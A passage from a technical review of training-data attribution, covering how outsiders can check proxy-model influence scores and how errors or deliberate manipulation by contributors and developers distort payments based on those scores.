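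$$a_i = \mathbb{E}\big[L(z;\theta_{\setminus i}) - L(z;\theta_{\text{all}})\big].$$

Here $\theta_{\setminus i}$ and $\theta_{\text{all}}$ are the weights after further training, and the average is over random orders of the data. Subtracting the loss under $\theta_{\text{all}}$ is necessary because most models have not fully converged, so further training changes them even when no example is missing.

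Wei and colleagues compared eight gradient methods with this standard, using small networks on four tabular datasets, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, and a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Plain gradient products, which are TracIn with only the final checkpoint, sometimes matched the measured sensitivities well at first, but less well as the further training continued. Several influence-function methods were steadier but never matched the sensitivities as well as gradient products did at their best. TRAK did poorly, possibly because it is designed to average over several models and had only one here.

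All the methods did much worse on images and text than on tabular data. For BERT, nearly all the measured sensitivities were close to zero. In almost every case, the same two of the 50 training phrases tested had the most influence: "outnumber the hits by three-to-one" and "a fresh infusion".

Sensitivity also differs from contribution, because a model may be insensitive to an example it has fully learned, even if it learned a lot from that example. On two of the tabular datasets, gradient scores were almost unrelated to the effect of leaving out an example and retraining from scratch. Seed noise may explain part of this mismatch.

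This test requires the finished weights, which an outsider lacks. An outsider could instead use a fine-tuning interface that accepts an already fine-tuned model, but the test would take too many jobs to be practical. For BERT, the test took 5,000 training runs and about 1,000 GPU-hours with 50 examples and 100 random orders. Most of the benefit of averaging over orders came from the first 10 or 20, but even 10 would require 500 fine-tuning jobs.

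### Influence that varies between runs

Other researchers treat the variation between runs as part of what attribution should measure. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network twice on handwritten digits, changing only the order of two images from the same class. Existing methods rated one of these images as highly influential when the network saw it early, and much less influential when the network saw it later.

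Randomness in training can make it unclear which of two examples matters more. Suppose removing example *p* always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing *q* raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. The average gain is the same. A developer who retrains once can count on a gain only by removing *p*, but one who trains 20 models and keeps the best has an 88 per cent chance of getting the 1-point gain by removing *q*.

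Panda and colleagues measure how easily one could tell from a model's behaviour whether its training data included a given example. They express this as the distance $\mu$ between two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. If $\mu$ is 1, a test with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would detect the example's removal in only 26 per cent of runs. Their method estimates $\mu$ from a single training run. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reliably found planted examples that steered the model's opinions. But it needs the weights at every training step, so an outsider could use it only on a proxy.

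Mlodozeniec and colleagues compare the spread of outputs over many training runs, with and without a given training example. In a small regression problem, removing one training point changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. They found similar cases among handwritten digits and confirmed them by retraining. The LDS averages over seeds, so finding such examples does not raise a method's score.

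### Comparing several proxies

An outsider can compute scores on several proxies and see whether they agree. Poor agreement puts an upper limit on their accuracy. If the scores of two proxies have a correlation of $r$ with each other, they cannot both have a correlation with the true effects above

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}},$$

which is 0.81 when $r$ is 0.3. Good agreement guarantees nothing, because both proxies can make the same mistakes.

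If the errors of three proxies were independent, the correlations between their scores would be enough to work out each proxy's accuracy, meaning its correlation with the true effects. The correlation between any two proxies would be the product of their accuracies, so pairwise correlations of 0.30, 0.24 and 0.20 would mean accuracies of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. But real proxies share some errors. For example, gradient scores from several families of language models follow answer format, and where this is misleading, it makes all the proxies look more accurate than they are.

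Scores from different proxies are also more likely to agree about kinds of text than about individual texts. In the arithmetic experiment, worked examples and simple facts such as "88 * 2 = 176" were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks as in the data overall. This pattern recurred across runs, but the rankings of individual blocks did not. An outsider should therefore compare proxies' scores within one kind of text. If the scores agree only between kinds, they may support a conclusion about worked examples as a group, but not about any single example.

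Comparing copies of the same proxy with different seeds shows how much noise remains in the scores. The outsider adds up each copy's scores over many random subsets, which takes no training, and correlates the sums. If two copies have a correlation of 0.2, the noise in each has $1/0.2 - 1 = 4$ times the variance of the signal. Call this ratio $c$. Vary and colleagues show that averaging $E$ copies instead of $K$ multiplies the LDS by

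$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c/K}{1+c/E}}.$$

With $c = 4$, going from two copies to ten raises the LDS by 46 per cent, and adding more copies can raise it by at most another 18 per cent. The formula doesn't involve the target's outputs, so an outsider can use it without knowing the LDS. In tests on three tasks, forecasts from small groups of copies, mostly two, were within 0.008 of the measured LDS. But averaging only removes noise, so errors due to the proxy's architecture remain.

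### Retraining the proxy

An outsider can also test the proxy's scores against retrained copies of the proxy. If the LDS is low, the scores are probably no use for the target either. A high LDS is weaker evidence that the scores are useful for the target, as the earlier example of a proxy that always predicts the average label shows.

Vary and colleagues found ways to do this test with fewer training runs. Two models per subset are enough to estimate the seed noise, because any difference between them comes from the seed. Suppose the averages of these pairs have a variance of 3 across subsets, and models trained on the same subset have a variance of 4. Averaging two models halves the seed variance to 2, so the choice of data accounts for the remaining 1, a third of the total. Correcting for the seed noise then raises a measured correlation of 0.2 to $0.2\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.35. On three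 tasks, this approach reproduced the usual five-seed LDS with two to five times fewer runs. With another correction, for the small number of subsets, estimates from 32 subsets were as accurate as those from 96 on CIFAR-10.

A more informative check uses another open model as a stand-in for the target. The outsider might retrain a deeper network on random subsets of the training data and test the proxy's scores against that network's outputs, as Zhang and colleagues did with their own targets. Repeating this for several designs the owner could plausibly have used gives a range for the proxy's accuracy. Its accuracy on the real target may still fall outside that range, especially if the target is much larger than any model the outsider can train.

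### Using a fine-tuning interface

A fine-tuning interface lets a customer create test cases in which it is known which examples cause a behaviour. The customer adds examples that teach an unusual behaviour to the fine-tuning data, then fine-tunes both the closed model and the proxy on it. Fine-tuning the closed model without the added examples confirms that they cause the behaviour. If the proxy's scores don't rank the added examples near the top, the customer has little reason to trust the scores in harder cases.

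Success is less informative, especially if the planted examples share a trigger word, as in the test of DAUNCE on OpenAI's models. Planting a habit through examples with no shared wording would be a harder test. In a related check that needs no retraining, *Concept-TRAK* tests whether the top-ranked training pictures contain the concept in question. But a picture can contain a concept without having had much effect on the model.

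For fine-tuning data, the customer can fine-tune the target's base model again without the fifth of the examples that the proxy scored highest, and compare the result with that of removing a random fifth. With 12 runs for each, as in the bad-advice study, this would take 24 jobs. It is the strongest check an outsider has, because it tests the scores on the target itself. It works only for groups of examples large enough to have a visible effect, and only while the provider still offers fine-tuning of that base model.

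### Correct order, wrong shares

Scores can pass all the tests based on ranking and still divide money unfairly. Suppose three contributors receive payment in proportion to their scores.

| Contributor | Target's score | Share of payment | Proxy's score | Share of payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 50% | 8 | 80% |
| B | 3 | 30% | 1.5 | 15% |
| C | 2 | 20% | 0.5 | 5% |

The three two-member subsets are A and B, A and C, and B and C. The target's scores for them sum to 8, 7 and 5, and the proxy's sum to 9.5, 8.5 and 2. Both sets of sums rank the subsets in the same order, so if the contributors' effects are additive, the proxy has a perfect LDS of 1 even though C receives only a quarter of the correct payment.

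Near-duplicates can also distort the shares. Tailor and colleagues point out that adding up individual scores over-counts examples that repeat each other. If two news agencies supply the same report, both may get full credit, although the model would have learned nearly as much from one copy.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024; a different Wang), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, consider a simpler payment rule. For each output, the $k$ training examples with the highest scores receive equal payments, and the rest receive nothing. The rule ignores small scores because they are less reliable than large ones. Payments then don't depend on the exact size of the scores, but the rule is crude. If each contributor supplied one example and $k$ were 1, A would receive everything under both models, even though B and C together account for half of the total.

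### How much error each use tolerates

Choosing training data tolerates the most error in the scores. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, selecting data using scores from GPT-2 with an LDS below 0.2 still worked better than random selection. The developer can also check the selection directly by training on it and measuring the loss.

Scores with large errors can also be useful for finding bad examples, provided that a person reviews the examples before deleting any, because false alarms then waste only the reviewer's time. In one of the tabular datasets, Wei and colleagues flipped 20 per cent of the labels, and the measured sensitivities separated flipped from correct labels with an AUC of 0.76. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a reviewer who inspects the top-ranked fifth of the examples would find about 46 per cent of the flipped labels, compared with 20 per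 cent in a random fifth.

Scores used to set payments must have the right relative sizes, and the effect of errors depends on how many texts each contributor supplied. Suppose the typical error in a text's score is five times the average score. A writer with a single text would then receive an almost random amount. For a publisher with 10,000 texts, independent errors would mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 5 per cent in the total payment. Errors that affect a whole genre or format in the same way would not cancel.

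A proxy's errors matter most in a dispute over one work and one output, because there are no other scores to average them with. The dispute also concerns the deployed model, which came from a different training run than the proxy. A high proxy score might justify asking the owner to compute the score on the target under supervision, but by itself it would be weak evidence that the work caused the output.

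### Manipulated scores

When payments depend on scores, contributors have a reason to inflate the scores. Wang, Deng and colleagues studied contributors who regularly supply data to a developer and can make small changes to it. In one attack, a contributor trains several models on similar data, then alters their own examples to increase the gradient product between those examples and likely test examples. This raised the contributor's payment to between 200 and 456 per cent of its original level. The other attack requires only queries to the developer's current model. The contributor alters examples so that the model has a high loss on them, because many attribution methods give unusual examples high scores. This raised payments to between 185 and 643 per cent of the original.

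The attack that used the contributor's own models still worked when those models differed slightly in architecture from the developer's. Several independent proxies might therefore all inflate the altered examples' scores, which would make agreement among the proxies misleading.

Participants can also manipulate credit in federated learning, where organisations such as hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) showed that one participant could inflate its measured contribution by adding a small batch of synthetic examples. The participant chose classes that were rare or missing in its own data, and tuned the examples so that their gradients pointed in the direction of the model's recent progress. The shared model's accuracy stayed about the same, but most of the honest participants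 received a smaller share of the credit.

A developer can also manipulate scores by changing how a model is trained, as Yadav and colleagues showed for simple classifiers. This may let the developer reduce payments without altering the data or the scoring method. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FU-AUTHOR* with a small language model trained on 20 popular out-of-copyright books. They treated 15 of the books as requiring payment to their authors and the other five as free. Then they trained the model further on the paid books while making it partly unlearn the free ones. They expected gradients to shrink on text the model had learned well and grow on text it was forgetting, which would shift the scores towards the free books.

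With TRAK, the authors' share of each dollar fell from 72 cents to 26. With LoGra, it fell to 60. A language model judge matched the generated text to the right book 82 per cent of the time, up from 67 per cent, so the model that generated the text still imitated the authors' styles. But that model's accuracy in predicting the next token of their books fell from 68 to 48 per cent, so the developer would pay the authors less and have a worse model. A milder version cut the authors' share under TRAK to 47 cents and left next-token accuracy at 58 per cent.

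A proxy could help against this kind of manipulation. If an outsider trains one on only the original books, the developer's later training cannot shift its gradients. But the proxy also would not reflect any real change that the later training made to the deployed model.
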